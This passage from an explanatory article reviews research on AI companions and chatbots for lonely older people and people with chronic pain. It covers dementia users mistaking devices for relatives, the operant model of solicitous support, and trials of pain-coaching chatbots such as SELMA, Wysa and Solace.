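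Jones told Bennett about Richard, a participant with mild cognitive impairment who video-called his niece and found her at work on her combine harvester. Richard had not seen her for a long time, and Jones said "his face lit up." It was probably his niece who cheered him up, and the speaker only connected the call. If calls like this produced most of the benefit, that would also explain why the speakers with screens did better.

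This remains unconfirmed, because Jones and colleagues did not report results separately for each activity. They suggest that people take in more when they can both see and hear, which would apply to a riddle as well as to a call with a relative. They also gave everyone in the same housing complex the same type of speaker, so livelier neighbours could account for the difference. There was no comparison group without a speaker, and the study began just after many American cities had relaxed pandemic restrictions, when people could see more of each other. A better test would compare a speaker that cannot make calls, a speaker that can, and a simple video phone.

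*Reducing Loneliness Among Aging Adults* (Jones, Hanus and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of Amazon speakers, points the other way. It followed 16 people aged 75 or over for eight weeks. According to Satake and colleagues, the lonelier participants were more likely to greet the speaker as they would a person, and those who greeted it this way tended to become less lonely. The sample is too small to provide more than a hint, but it suggests that treating a device as a person may be part of what helps.

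Murayama and Takase (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*, ran a randomised trial of a small talking robot, BOCCO emo, with lonely people in and around Tokyo, whose average age was 82. Over four weeks, loneliness fell by 3.1 points more in the group with the robot than in the group without it, on a scale from 20 to 80 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 5.9). The researchers had planned the trial around a difference of seven points, which they considered meaningful. How often participants saw or phoned friends and family did not clearly change.

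*A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a two-month study of an AI care robot for older people living alone. Loneliness, isolation and depression improved more in the 30 people who had the robot than in the 30 who did not. However, the robot's replies were written by trained staff, who worked in shifts around the clock and read what each person had said. The robot spoke these replies aloud, and relatives could also send messages through it. The trial is therefore closer to telephone befriending than to a test of companion AI.

 

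### When someone mistakes the device for a relative

People readily treat these devices as family. Satake and colleagues report that users of Hyodol, a doll-shaped talking robot, called it a "grandchild" without prompting. Those users had no diagnosed cognitive disorder and presumably knew it was a doll, but someone with dementia may not realize this.

Suppose an 86-year-old woman with dementia lives alone, and a carer visits twice a day. A device on her kitchen table asks each morning how she slept, and she has come to believe it is her daughter Ruth. She is calmer than before she had the device, but she tells the real Ruth not to bother visiting because "Ruth's already here". When she slips in the bathroom, she tells the device and assumes her family knows. A device that speaks first is easier to mistake for a person, because in her experience only people start conversations.

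The objection to leaving her with this belief is that it wrongs her even if she never finds out. She wants her daughter's love and attention, but she has a machine that imitates how they sound. The philosopher Robert Sparrow made a similar argument in 2002, that people gain much from robot pets only by deluding themselves about what the pets are. The hint that personification drives the benefit strengthens this objection, because a company could then make its device more effective by making it more misleading. In interviews described in the scoping review, 17 older people in London and eight outpatients with mild cognitive impairment in Osaka shared part of this worry. They saw a companion robot's potential for company but were concerned that it might replace human contact.

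The reply is that comfort matters more to someone who can no longer remember the truth. If a carer tells the woman every morning that the voice is not Ruth, she may be upset each time and have forgotten by lunchtime. The best evidence for this reply comes from robot pets, such as the seal Paro and the dog AIBO, which respond to people but do not talk. Murayama and Takase cite randomised trials in which Paro and AIBO each reduced loneliness among people in residential care, although a trial of Pepper, a humanoid robot, found no significant change.

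The trials of robot pets support using them for comfort. They do not support having a device impersonate a relative, because none of them tested a talking device that its user took for one. A robot seal moves when someone strokes it, but it does not imitate a family member. A resident who mistook it for a live animal might worry about feeding it, but she would not send her family away because of that mistake.

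The woman's carer can reasonably stop correcting her, but the device should not encourage the belief that it is Ruth. It should not use Ruth's name or a copy of her voice, and it could begin each conversation by saying what it is. If the woman asks whether it is Ruth, it should say no, gently and briefly, and offer to ring Ruth. If she asks for a sister who died years ago, it can invite her to talk about her sister without pretending to be her or announcing the death. The woman may tell only the device about a fall, so it also needs a way to alert her carer, and she or someone acting for her should agree to this beforehand.

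If she still believes that the device is Ruth, her family has to weigh how much it calms her against how much the belief harms her. If it soothes her at night and Ruth keeps visiting, it may be worth keeping. If she has begun to turn Ruth away, or is frightened by a voice she doesn't recognize, a robot cat would be a safer choice. The decision is easier if someone asked her early in her illness what she would want. China has special rules for older users of companion AI, but her family still has to judge whether the device is doing her good.

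## How sympathy can ease or worsen life with pain

Most companion AI is designed to comfort people, but psychologists have argued since the 1970s that some kinds of comfort make life harder for people in chronic pain. Their evidence is mainly about comfort from spouses and parents, so it applies to companion AI only if a chatbot's sympathy works in a similar way.

### Five answers to one message

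Someone writes, "My back is so bad I cancelled dinner again." Pain researchers would distinguish five kinds of reply:

| Response | What it does | Sample reply |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | Shows that the listener understands the person's feelings and that they make sense | "Of course you're fed up. You were hurting, and you missed something you wanted to do." |
| Empathy | Takes in, or shares, what the person feels | "You sound really low. Were you looking forward to seeing them?" |
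| Solicitous response | Gives extra attention, help or permission to rest | "You poor thing. Stay in bed, and I'll tell them you can't do next week either." |
| Distraction | Turns attention away from the pain | "Shall we do the crossword?" |
| Punishing response | Shows irritation, or ignores the person | "Not again. You're always letting people down." |

Validation and empathy overlap, and *Empathy and validation in chronic pain couples* (Teichmüller, Galstyan and colleagues, 2025) treats them together. But validation has to be communicated to the other person, while empathy can be felt in silence. Validation also concerns the feeling rather than the decision, so the sample reply does not say that cancelling was wise. Its opposite, invalidation, means treating the person's experience as unreal or unacceptable. Punishing replies usually do this, but a cheerful "It can't be that bad" can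 too.

"Solicitous" is harder to define. *Navigating the biopsychosocial landscape* (Rinaudo, Van de Velde and colleagues, 2025) defines it as excessive sympathy and attention. *Spousal Support for Patients With Rheumatoid Arthritis* (Pow, Stephenson and colleagues, 2018) measured it by asking whether a spouse had comforted the patient and expressed concern, which many people would call empathy. *Social Interaction in Pain* (Cano and Williams, 2010) discusses the strictest definition, under which a response is solicitous only if it leads to more pain behaviour, so solicitousness could never be harmless. Most researchers classify responses by what they look like, so a finding about "solicitous spouses" may concern anything from taking over the cooking to saying a kind word.

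The person in pain may also hear something different from what the speaker meant. Akbari, Mohammadi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretations of partners' responses to pain behaviours*, interviewed 27 people with chronic low back pain in Tehran, and their partners, about eight imaginary responses. Many patients took an offer of help as a sign of understanding, but a few took it to mean that their partner thought they were weak. Patients often interpreted practical suggestions, and encouragement to carry on with a task, as a failure to understand. Inviting someone to say more about the pain was the only response that nobody considered invalidating.

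### How attention might reward pain

Wilbert Fordyce, an American psychologist, set out the case against solicitousness in a 1976 book, *Behavioral Methods for Chronic Pain and Illness*. His operant model holds that the consequences of a behaviour make it more or less likely to recur. It concerns pain behaviour, which means anything that shows other people that someone hurts, such as limping, wincing, lying down or saying so. The model can be told as a series of steps:

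1. A man with a bad back winces while clearing the table and says that it hurts.
2. His wife takes the plates, tells him to lie down and sits with him.
3. He has gained her attention and escaped the washing-up, so he becomes slightly more likely to stop and lie down next time.
4. Clearing the table earns him no such attention and often hurts, so he does it less.
5. His body weakens with disuse, ordinary chores hurt more, and the sequence starts again.

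In this account, the pattern can occur without anyone faking or even noticing it. Butler (2017), in *The wit and wisdom of Wilbert (Bill) Fordyce*, compares the pattern to what happens when a small child falls over in a playground. If the parents look worried, the child cries, but if they smile and blow on the sore knee, the child goes back to playing.

Treatment based on the model changes the consequences. Staff measure how much a patient can do, set an exercise quota and reward the patient for meeting it. The patient stops when the quota is met, not when the pain becomes too much. The review *Operant learning theory in pain and chronic pain rehabilitation* also describes giving medication by the clock, so that patients don't have to complain to get it. Division 22's *foundations from the Foundation*, a history page from American rehabilitation psychologists, describes how Fordyce and his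 colleagues used such methods in the early 1970s to increase activity and reduce medication among hospital inpatients. Rewards can therefore change what people in pain do, but this does not show that their families' sympathy had disabled them.

Fordyce also taught patients that "hurt and harm are not synonyms". The pain of a new injury signals damage, but chronic pain often doesn't. Someone who spends a week in bed to protect an old back injury may lose strength without preventing any harm.

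### Pain talk as a bid for closeness

Cano and Williams accept that rewards matter but think the operant model misses much of what people are doing when they talk about pain. Someone who says "This pain is really getting me down" is telling a partner something private. In Harry Reis and Phillip Shaver's model of intimacy, two people grow closer when one discloses a feeling and the other responds with understanding. Feeling understood also helps the first person calm down. If the partner ignores the remark to avoid rewarding it, the person in pain may take this as rejection.

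If someone brings up her pain ten times a day, an operant psychologist would expect a sympathetic answer to encourage her to mention it more often. But Cano and Williams suggest that she may be repeating herself because nobody has taken her distress seriously, in which case a good answer should make her repeat it less.

Cano and Williams draw on optimal matching theory, which holds that support works best when it fits what the person wants. Someone who confides a feeling usually wants care, and may feel rebuffed by a list of remedies. Cano and Williams therefore propose that partners could fuss less over practical matters when the person in pain expresses a feeling, but should be cautious about giving less emotional support.

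People also have practical reasons to mention pain. In interviews for *Experiences and impact of chronic pain in South Africans*, one woman described a friend who bathes and dresses her, cleans her house and rings her family when she is unwell. A man told the person he lives with about his pain in case he died in the night. Another woman wanted people to know so that they wouldn't think she was lazy. The first woman needed someone to fetch water, so a kind remark about her feelings would have been a poor answer.

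### What happens between partners

Teichmüller and colleagues found only 11 studies of empathy or validation in couples living with chronic pain. Six measured couples only once, mostly by filming them and coding what they said. Five followed couples over time, but four of those used the same group of older people with knee osteoarthritis.

The osteoarthritis studies give the clearest evidence that warmth does not have to make people inactive. Patients improved faster in physical function over 18 months if their spouses became more empathic when the patients expressed more pain. In a 22-day diary study, patients were more active on days when they felt their spouse understood and respected how active they wanted to be. Pressure from a spouse did not help, and men were less active on days when they felt more of it.

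Empathy has a weaker connection with pain itself. Among 50 couples in which the woman had vulvodynia, a form of genital pain, empathy was associated with a better relationship and quality of life but not with less pain. Among 95 couples in another study, validation had no clear link with anything the researchers measured, but invalidation was associated with more helplessness and distress. There is therefore somewhat better evidence for avoiding invalidation than for adding validation.

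In the study with the lowest risk of bias, men in pain whose partners validated them more reported more pain and less satisfaction with their marriages. The couples were discussing a disagreement, and the researchers measured everything at about the same time, so the study could not show whether validation had done any harm.

Teichmüller and colleagues report finding no evidence that solicitousness is harmful, but one of their 11 studies suggests it may be. Over 12 months, patients whose spouses became less solicitous developed fewer physical limitations and were more active. Another analysis of the same group found no link between solicitousness and physical function, so the question is unsettled.

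A broader review by Rinaudo and colleagues covers 40 studies of social support, only eight of which followed people over time. People who believed that support was available to them were less depressed in 15 of 16 analyses. However, 18 of 30 analyses found no association between perceived support and pain intensity.

In the same review, eight of 13 analyses linked "spousal responses" with more pain, but this category includes both kindness and hostility. Four of the eight concerned negative responses, such as irritation, and one combined several kinds. Only three concerned solicitous responses alone, and in two of those the link disappeared when researchers accounted for other factors. All five studies behind these analyses were cross-sectional, meaning they measured the responses and the pain at the same time.

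### When worse pain brings more help

People in worse pain may get more help, just as lonelier people may turn to chatbots more. For example, each of two husbands might cook dinner and fetch a hot-water bottle whenever his wife's pain passes 6 out of 10. One wife's pain might pass 6 on five days a week and the other's on one. In a survey, the husband who helps more would have the wife in more pain, although both men follow the same rule and neither has made anything worse.

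In a study covered by Teichmüller and colleagues' review, spouses watched videos of their partners lifting canisters of sand and guessed how much it hurt. People whose spouses guessed more accurately had more trouble in daily life and saw less of other people. Being accurately understood may have harmed them, or they may have been in more severe pain, which is easier to see.

*Interpersonal dyadic influences on transitions between pain states* (Birkinshaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reduced this problem by including only studies with at least two measurements over time. It covers 52 studies, 38 of parents and children and 14 of partners. Four of the partner studies, with 511 couples, examined solicitous behaviour. Seven of the nine results that the review lists from those four studies showed no significant effect.

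One of the other two studies linked solicitousness with more tender points in people with fibromyalgia. The review lists the other, by Pow and colleagues, as showing an improvement in pain, but the original paper reports that pain got worse. Both significant results therefore point towards harm. Birkinshaw and colleagues rate the evidence as very low certainty, and four studies that mostly found no effect cannot rule out a small one in either direction.

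Pow and colleagues came closest to separating cause from effect. They telephoned 29 people with rheumatoid arthritis and their spouses twice a day for a week. When a spouse reported being more solicitous than usual (giving more comfort and concern) in the first half of the day, the patient's pain tended to rise by evening, by 0.35 points on a 0-to-10 scale for each extra point of solicitousness. When the patient's pain was worse than usual early in the day, the spouse tended to become more solicitous later. Solicitousness and pain may therefore increase each other.

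Expressions of love and esteem had the opposite association. Pain was 0.48 points lower for each point by which spouses reported more of these than usual. Pow and colleagues suggest that patients may take worry as a sign that their spouse doubts they can cope, and esteem as a sign that they are valued.

The results are tentative. The patients' own reports of how much comfort they had received did not predict their pain, and only a small fraction of the 800 patients invited by letter took part with their partners. A spouse may also have offered comfort because a flare was already beginning.

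### From a spouse's sympathy to a chatbot's

A designer might conclude from this that companions should ration their sympathy. The reasoning would be that solicitous partners worsen pain and disability by rewarding pain behaviour with attention, and that a sympathetic chatbot will make its users more disabled in the same way, because its attention is rewarding too.

The research on partners gives this argument only weak support, since most of the results over time show no effect. The proposed mechanism has somewhat better support. According to *Pain*, a review of how humans and other animals express pain, rewards can change pain behaviour in controlled settings, but the operant model leaves much of human pain communication unexplained. In an experiment reported in *When shared pain is not half the pain* (2021), patients with chronic pain reported more pain and showed stronger brain responses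 when a habitually solicitous spouse was present. That experiment was very small, however, and learning over years of marriage may differ from learning over months with an app.

A chatbot can sympathise, but unlike a solicitous spouse, it can't take over chores, so complaining to it doesn't get anyone out of the washing-up. This difference is shrinking as assistants learn to act on their users' behalf. One that can send messages could cancel a dinner and write the apology, which would make withdrawing almost effortless.

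In the operant model, a reward strengthens a behaviour when the reward depends on that behaviour, so a chatbot's attention, though plentiful, is not necessarily harmful. If a husband looks up from his phone only when his wife groans, she learns to groan. A companion that shows equal interest in her garden and her back pain does not reward her for talking about pain, even if it talks to her for hours. It would do so if it became warmer or wrote longer replies whenever she mentioned pain. A companion with a memory could make this worse by opening every conversation with "How's the pain today?"

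Attention divided evenly between pain and other topics may still have a drawback, because a chatbot, unlike a spouse, doesn't get tired of discussing pain. A user who spends two hours going over a bad day with it doesn't go out or phone anyone in that time.

A companion most resembles a solicitous spouse when it endorses avoidance. It can't help physically, but it can say, "You did the right thing, your body needs rest." Butler complains that health professionals too often tell patients not to do anything that hurts. A companion that tends to agree with its user could repeat this advice every night, when she is deciding what to do the next day.

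An AI companion may not provide all the benefits of a spouse's understanding either. A husband's understanding can improve the marriage, which a companion's listening cannot do, and his love matters partly because he could have withheld it. If someone tells the companion everything first, they may also tell their husband less. A companion may still bring some relief, since people feel less lonely after talking to a chatbot that makes them feel heard. *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots* adds that putting feelings into words may ease distress whatever the reply. But its intervention was with caregivers, who are more like the tired spouse than the person in pain.

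No study appears to have tested this inference directly in AI. The three reviews concern human relationships, and the main trials of chatbots for loneliness did not specifically recruit people in pain. A direct test could give people with chronic back pain one of three versions of a companion for six months. One would only validate feelings, another would also help plan activity, and the third would offer sympathy and encourage rest. Researchers should count steps and outings as well as ask about them. Fordyce's team watched patients exercise because, as Butler recalls, people tend to report doing more when they know that is the hoped-for answer.

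### A reply that leaves room for dinner

Until someone runs such a trial, a designer can combine the low-risk parts of each view. The woman who cancelled dinner might be 52 and have had back pain for six years. Her doctors have found nothing dangerous and have advised her to keep active. The companion could answer, "That's miserable, especially when it's happened before. No wonder you're fed up." It could then ask whether she wants to talk about tonight or think about next time, to find out whether she wants comfort or practical help.

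Suppose a woman with back pain cancels a restaurant meal with friends, then tells her companion AI that she feels guilty and that they will soon stop inviting her. The companion can say that the worry makes sense, because these friends matter to her. It should not assure her that cancelling was right, since it doesn't know that, or suggest that she should have gone. If she wants to plan, it can ask which part of the evening would have been too much for her back. She says it was sitting on a restaurant chair for two hours. She decides to invite one friend round on Saturday for 40 minutes, with a sofa to lie on if she needs it.

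On Saturday evening the companion asks about her friend before it asks about her back. If she says her back hurt but they laughed a lot, the companion can ask what was so funny. If she cancelled again, it should be as warm as before, because a cooler reply would punish her for being honest. They can also agree on a set time to talk about pain, much as Fordyce's successors give medicine at fixed times, as long as she can always raise a new or frightening symptom at once.

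This approach has some indirect support. Birkinshaw and colleagues list a four-week diary study of 80 couples in which pain worsened when partners rewarded pain behaviour and improved when they rewarded signs of being well. They rate the study as at high risk of bias. The osteoarthritis diaries also suggest letting the woman choose how much to do, even if she chooses to rest on Saturday so that she can go to work on Monday.

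### Acute injury, cancer and disbelief

The same reply could be dangerous if the woman had fallen downstairs that morning. New pain may be a warning, and she may need rest or an X-ray. The companion should ask when the pain began and whether it has changed before helping her plan an outing. If she mentions numbness between her legs or trouble passing urine, it should tell her to get emergency care. The reviews offer little guidance on new pain because, apart from pain after surgery, they cover pain that has already lasted for months.

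Even long-lasting cancer pain may mean that the disease has spread or that the dose of painkiller is too low, so a companion that treated the pain as a habit to unlearn could delay relief. Teichmüller and colleagues left cancer pain out of their review because its characteristics and treatment differ. Operant ideas may still apply, since hopelessness can lead people with cancer to eat and move less than they could. But a dying man who cancels dinner to save his strength for his granddaughter's visit is using it for what he values most, and a companion would be right to give a solicitous reply such as "Rest now, so you can enjoy her tomorrow."

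If a woman's doctors have disbelieved her, she may think that someone who suggests a short visit from a friend is also saying her pain can't be so bad. Many of the patients Akbari and colleagues interviewed took encouragement this way. Fordyce used to tell patients "It's only pain", usually during or after a rehabilitation programme, and Butler remembers that some were shocked or angry. The same remark would be insulting from a chatbot that has never examined the patient.

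The companion should first make clear that it believes her pain is real, and this belief should not depend on her trying harder. It can ask what happened at the clinic and help her write down what the pain stops her from doing, so the next doctor has specific details to work with. It can believe that she hurts without endorsing her theory about the cause. Plans for going out can wait until she raises them or agrees to discuss them. If Cano and Williams are right, she may then need to spend less of each conversation proving that she is in pain.

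## Chatbots that coach people with chronic pain

Some chatbots are designed mainly to coach people with chronic pain, teaching them exercises that psychologists use in therapy. Researchers have tested several of these chatbots in randomised trials with patients, which is more than they have done for general companions. However, most of the chatbots followed scripts and could not converse freely.

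### Coaching and company

Coaching has a goal, exercises and an end. *A Smartphone-Based Health Care Chatbot to Promote Self-Management of Chronic Pain (SELMA)* (Hauser-Ulrich, Künzli and colleagues, 2020) describes a Swiss chatbot that spends three weeks explaining how pain works and five weeks on exercises, then sums up and says goodbye. Companions usually have no such plan, and one hasn't failed if someone chats to it about football for a year and is no different afterwards.

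Products often blur the roles of coach and companion. *Delivery of a Mental Health Intervention for Chronic Pain*, the plan for a study of a chatbot called Wysa, describes this coach as a "companion" for people learning to live with pain. A general assistant such as ChatGPT can take on both roles in one evening. But a coach, unlike a companion, has succeeded when its user no longer needs it. Claiming to treat pain may also make a product a medical device.

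### What CBT and ACT ask people to do

Most pain coaches draw on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which uses structured exercises to change unhelpful thoughts and habits. One such exercise is pacing. A man who feels well on Saturday might garden for three hours and then spend two days in bed. With pacing, he would garden for 20 minutes on good and bad days alike, and slowly build up from there. He stops when the time is up, as with Fordyce's exercise quotas.

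*Internet Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy for Painful Chronic Pancreatitis* describes an online course that teaches pacing, relaxation and ways to challenge unhelpful thoughts. In a pilot trial with 30 people, half of those who took the course improved by more than 30%, compared with 13% of the control group, a difference of about five people.

Another exercise, graded exposure, helps people return to movements they fear. Someone who thinks bending will injure their back may stop bending, grow weaker and never find out whether they were right. A therapist helps them list the movements they avoid and start with an easy one. Before each attempt, the person says what they expect to happen, and afterwards they compare this with what happened.

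Kandasamy, Lee and colleagues describe four autistic teenagers in *Book of Posters* (2026), a collection of pain research summaries. The teenagers had avoided using a painful limb for at least a year, and earlier CBT had not reduced their fear. A new programme had them practise the movements they feared before the fear had eased. All four became less afraid and took up activities they had been avoiding. They also had physiotherapy and help with medication, and there was no comparison group, so the cases illustrate the method but don't prove that it works.

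Acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT) helps people pursue what they value even while they feel discomfort. Suppose a woman thinks, "I can't sing in the choir while I hurt like this." A CBT therapist might suggest that she test the thought by going for half an hour, while an ACT therapist might ask why singing matters to her and help her go even if she still has the thought and the pain. *A Digital Mental Health Intervention in an Orthopedic Setting* describes a version of Wysa that takes the ACT approach, encouraging users to "engage with things that bring joy, despite having pain".

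*A Therapeutic Conversational Agent (Solace) for Management of Chronic Pain* (Slepian, Buryk-Iggers and colleagues, 2026) reports that many large trials have found that cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) reduces pain and disability, and that growing evidence suggests acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT) works about as well. The benefits tend to be modest. *Telehealth and Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy-Based Treatments for High-Impact Chronic Pain* (2025) compared usual care with two kinds of remote CBT, sessions with a health coach or an online programme completed alone, in 2,331 people whose pain severely limited their lives. ConsultantLive's *Remote CBT for Chronic Pain Shows Modest but Lasting Benefits* reports that people who had a health coach did better at three months than those who used the online programme, but not later.

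Personal goals may matter as much as technique. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) describes a trial in which a programme built around US veterans' own health goals reduced pain's interference with their lives more than group CBT did. But the programme also offered treatments such as acupuncture, so the goals may not explain the difference.

### Five trials of pain chatbots

Zamora-Tortosa, Heredia-Ciuró and colleagues (2026) pooled five randomised trials with 572 participants in *Effectiveness of Conversational Agents on Patient-Reported Outcomes in Chronic Pain Management*. Compared with control groups, people who used a chatbot had less pain (standardised mean difference −0.77, 95% confidence interval −1.03 to −0.51) and less anxiety (−0.56, −0.83 to −0.28). The reviewers rated the certainty of both results as low. Effects on depression (−0.25) and stress (−0.29) were smaller and even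 less certain, and there was no clear effect on well-being.

All five chatbots except Wysa were rule-based, meaning they followed fixed rules to choose among messages that people had written in advance.

| Chatbot | Participants | Comparison | Result on the trial's main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SELMA (CBT) | 102 adults with various kinds of pain | Weekly motivational quotations | No clear difference in how much pain impaired daily life |
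| Exercise coach on the messaging app LINE | 94 Japanese workers with neck, shoulder or back pain | Usual workplace exercises | Less severe pain |
| Exercise and education on LINE | 99 Japanese patients with chronic low back pain | Usual medical care | No clear difference in work productivity |
| Wysa (mental health support) | 79 Canadians with arthritis or diabetes | No treatment | Less depression and anxiety, but no clear difference in stress |
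| BalanceUP (headache coaching) | 198 adults with frequent headaches | Waiting list | Better mental well-being |

The trial of Japanese workers probably accounts for much of the large pooled effect on pain. Two other trials measured pain severity and neither found a clear difference, although the Japanese back patients were more likely to feel that their condition had improved. The reviewers judged all three trials to be at high risk of bias.

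The confidence interval for pain also looks too narrow. The reviewers report using a random-effects model, which should give a wide interval when trials disagree as much as these did. A rough recalculation from their figures, assuming trials of similar size, gives an interval of about −1.35 to −0.19. The average benefit could therefore be very large or hardly noticeable.

Average pain fell about as much in people who received only quotations as in those who used SELMA. On a scale from 0 to 10, it fell from 5.85 to 5.33 in the 38 people who completed the SELMA programme, a statistically significant drop, and from 5.88 to 5.42 in the 23 who completed the trial with only quotations. For impairment, the trial's main outcome, the confidence interval ran from 0.7 points better with SELMA to 1.1 points worse, so a modest benefit is still possible.

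MacNeill, Doucet and Luke (2024), in *Effectiveness of a Mental Health Chatbot for People With Chronic Diseases*, had better results with Wysa. They encouraged participants to use it at least twice a week for four weeks, and analysed data from 68 people. Average depression scores, on a scale from 0 to 27, fell from 8.7 to 5.3 among people who used Wysa and from 7.8 to 7.6 among those who received nothing. This is a useful improvement for people whose depression was mostly mild. But the untreated group was not given another activity or similar attention, so the trial cannot show how much of the benefit came from what Wysa taught.

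The trial also provides little evidence about pain. MacNeill and colleagues did not measure it, and 32 of the 68 participants had diabetes, which does not always cause pain. Since only this trial and the headache trial measured anxiety with a dedicated questionnaire, the pooled result for anxiety may not apply to people with conditions such as back pain.

Average ages in the five trials ranged from 38 to 48, and the programmes lasted from 4 to 12 weeks. None of the trials had a long follow-up, so they cannot show whether people kept pacing themselves once the messages stopped.

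### Solace, a chatbot built on language models

The rule-based coaches were predictable but frustrating to talk to. Ten SELMA users complained that they couldn't type their own answers or that the conversation was too rigid. Solace, which the Canadian company ManagingLife built for people with chronic pain, uses large language models to compose its replies, so it can respond to whatever someone types. Slepian and colleagues explain how it works:

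1. The user types a message or picks a suggested opening.
2. Coordinating software passes the message to one of several specialised programs, known as agents. One of them, for example, handles the move from one stage of a session to the next.
3. The agent drafts a reply, usually of one to four sentences, using material on CBT, ACT and related therapies.
4. A separate check looks for problems such as mishandled talk of suicide, a medical emergency or prescription drugs.
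5. If the draft passes, the user sees it. If it fails, the system discards it and another agent writes a safer reply, which may direct the user to professional help.

The researchers paid people with chronic pain £18 each to try Solace, and 175 of them talked to it for at least 25 minutes. The average session lasted 39 minutes. Participants found Solace very easy to use, and afterwards reported less fear of movement, less anxiety and less interference from pain. These improvements were small, and the study had no control group.

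The questions about anxiety and interference asked how people had felt over the past seven days. Participants answered them before and after a single conversation, so they were describing almost the same week twice. The conversation could hardly have changed how much pain had interfered with that week. Any improvement in their answers may have come from viewing the week more positively after talking to Solace, or from wanting to please the researchers.

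The study did not test the safety checks because none of the conversations activated them, although its abstract reports that they "performed appropriately". Medication came up in 89 conversations, but nobody asked Solace to recommend any. Longer use would probably bring harder cases. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, 8% of participants triggered a safety alert within two weeks. The participants were not pain patients, and none of the alerts turned out to involve suicidal thoughts.

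Lomanowska, Liang and colleagues (2026) later analysed the transcripts of the same 175 conversations for another summary in *Book of Posters*. They found that Solace suggested relaxation, mindfulness, gentle movement and graded progression, in a style like motivational interviewing, in which a counsellor draws out a person's own reasons for change. The transcripts don't show whether anyone followed the advice.

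Three of the researchers behind this analysis, Slepian, Nguyen and Janmohamed, list ManagingLife among their affiliations, and all three also worked on the first study. Slepian led Solace's initial development and also judged whether its replies in sensitive conversations were appropriate. Readers would have more reason to trust an independent reviewer's verdict, even if it were the same. Slepian and colleagues call for randomised trials and cite one of Therabot, a generative chatbot for mental health, in which symptoms of depression and anxiety improved more than they did among people on a waiting list. That result makes a benefit from Solace plausible, but Therabot was not a treatment for pain.

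### Software that adjusted a therapist's time

AI can also help by deciding when a patient needs a human. John Piette of the University of Michigan and his colleagues tested this with 278 US veterans who had chronic back pain. Their average age was 64, and 89% were men. Neuroscience News reprints the trial's abstract.

The control group was offered ten weekly 45-minute telephone sessions of CBT with a therapist. Patients in the other group used short automated calls to report each day on how they were doing. Each week, the software used these reports to recommend a 45-minute or 15-minute call with a therapist, or a recorded message from one. It used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different options and learns to favour those that work. The trial's plan, *Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools*, proposed to judge patients' progress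 by their daily step counts.

Piette's team wanted to show that this cheaper approach was not meaningfully worse than full therapy, and it succeeded. After three months, the software group scored 0.72 points lower than the full-therapy group on a disability scale from 0 to 24, with a confidence interval from 2.06 points better to 0.62 worse. After six months, 37% of the software group had improved meaningfully in disability, compared with 19% of the full-therapy group. The programme used less than half as much therapist time.

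University of Michigan's *AI could help patients with chronic pain avoid opioids* reports that 82% of the software group completed all ten weeks, compared with 57% of those offered full sessions. But listening to a recording takes much less effort than a 45-minute call, so the two completion rates are not directly comparable.

A therapist still provided the treatment in this trial, and the software did not converse with anyone. The results therefore support using AI to allocate therapists' limited time, but not to replace therapists.

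A trial of 764 patients in the US veterans' health system suggests that live sessions may not always be necessary. In RheumNow's *Self-Directed Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Chronic Pain* (2026), patients who worked through CBT on their own reported less interference from pain after four months than those who saw a clinician (5.26 against 6.23 on a scale from 0 to 10). They also completed more of their sessions. But human coaches recorded personal feedback for them every week, according to MIMS's *Self-directed CBT a viable alternative to clinician-delivered CBT for chronic pain*. A chatbot could produce similar feedback, but patients might care less about it if they knew nobody had looked at their work.

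### Whether a strong bond helps

Therapists call a patient's bond with the therapist, and their agreement on goals and how to reach them, the "working alliance". Patients with a stronger alliance tend to do better in therapy, although some may like their therapist more because they are already improving. A bond with a chatbot could help in the same way, since someone who trusts a coach may be more willing to try a movement that frightens them. SELMA's users praised its empathy and the way it held them to their tasks.

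But the bond with SELMA did not lead to a clear improvement. After eight weeks, SELMA's users rated their bond with it at 5.9 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.5 in the group that received quotations, but pain impaired the lives of both groups about equally. People who answered more of SELMA's messages did not improve more either. The trial was too small to rule out a modest link, but Hauser-Ulrich and colleagues' results give no reason to treat a strong bond as a sign that coaching is working.

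Bonds with a chatbot can also form quickly. After one half-hour conversation, at least half of Solace's users gave a score of 5 or more out of 7 to the statement that it was "genuinely concerned for my welfare". Slepian and colleagues suggest that such questions may not suit software, because psychologists wrote them for human therapists. If these users meant their answers literally, though, they believed that the program cared about them.

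The other parts of the alliance carry less risk. A woman and a chatbot can agree that she will walk to the shop by Friday without her thinking that it cares about her. The bond becomes a problem if she says she went when she didn't, to avoid disappointing the chatbot, or if she keeps finding new difficulties to keep the sessions going. A coach that tries to protect the bond may also avoid saying anything unwelcome. One user of a stress-coaching chatbot in *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal* had received "lots of validation" and thought being challenged might have been better.

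Researchers could test whether the bond with the coach helps by giving two groups the same exercises, assigning one group a warm coach and the other a plain-spoken coach, and measuring how much people move three months after the coaching ends.

### A session that hands control back

Suppose a man of 61 has had back pain for seven years. His doctor has found nothing dangerous and wants him to move more. He used to plant bulbs with his granddaughter every autumn, but now he is afraid to kneel. A first session with a coach might go like this:

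1. The coach asks whether the pain is new or has changed. If it has, the coach tells him to contact his doctor and leaves the exercises for another time.
2. It asks what he would most like to do again, and he chooses the bulbs.
3. It asks how long he has managed in the garden lately. He says 12, 8 and 10 minutes on three different days, so he decides to start with 8, which he managed every time.
4. He writes down what he expects to happen if he kneels, which is two days in bed.
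5. He plans to garden for 8 minutes every other day and to stop when the timer rings, even if he feels fine. After a week he will compare his prediction with what happened and decide whether to add a minute.
6. He decides what to do in a flare, which is to halve the time instead of giving up.
7. He copies the plan onto a card for the fridge and tells his granddaughter about it. The coach arranges to talk again in a week, not the next day.

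The coach does less in later sessions. By the fourth week it asks him to propose the next step before it offers one, and by the seventh he reviews the week himself while it only asks questions. In the eighth and last session he writes down what he has learned, and the reminders stop. If he comes back during a flare in March, the coach first asks what is on his card. If he says he will miss their talks, it can ask who else would like to hear about the garden.

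*Experiences With a Multicomponent Digital Behavioral Pain Management Intervention* reports that a pain-coaching chatbot taught little to some adults with sickle cell disease who already knew their condition well. A coach should therefore ask people what they have already tried before it explains pain to them.

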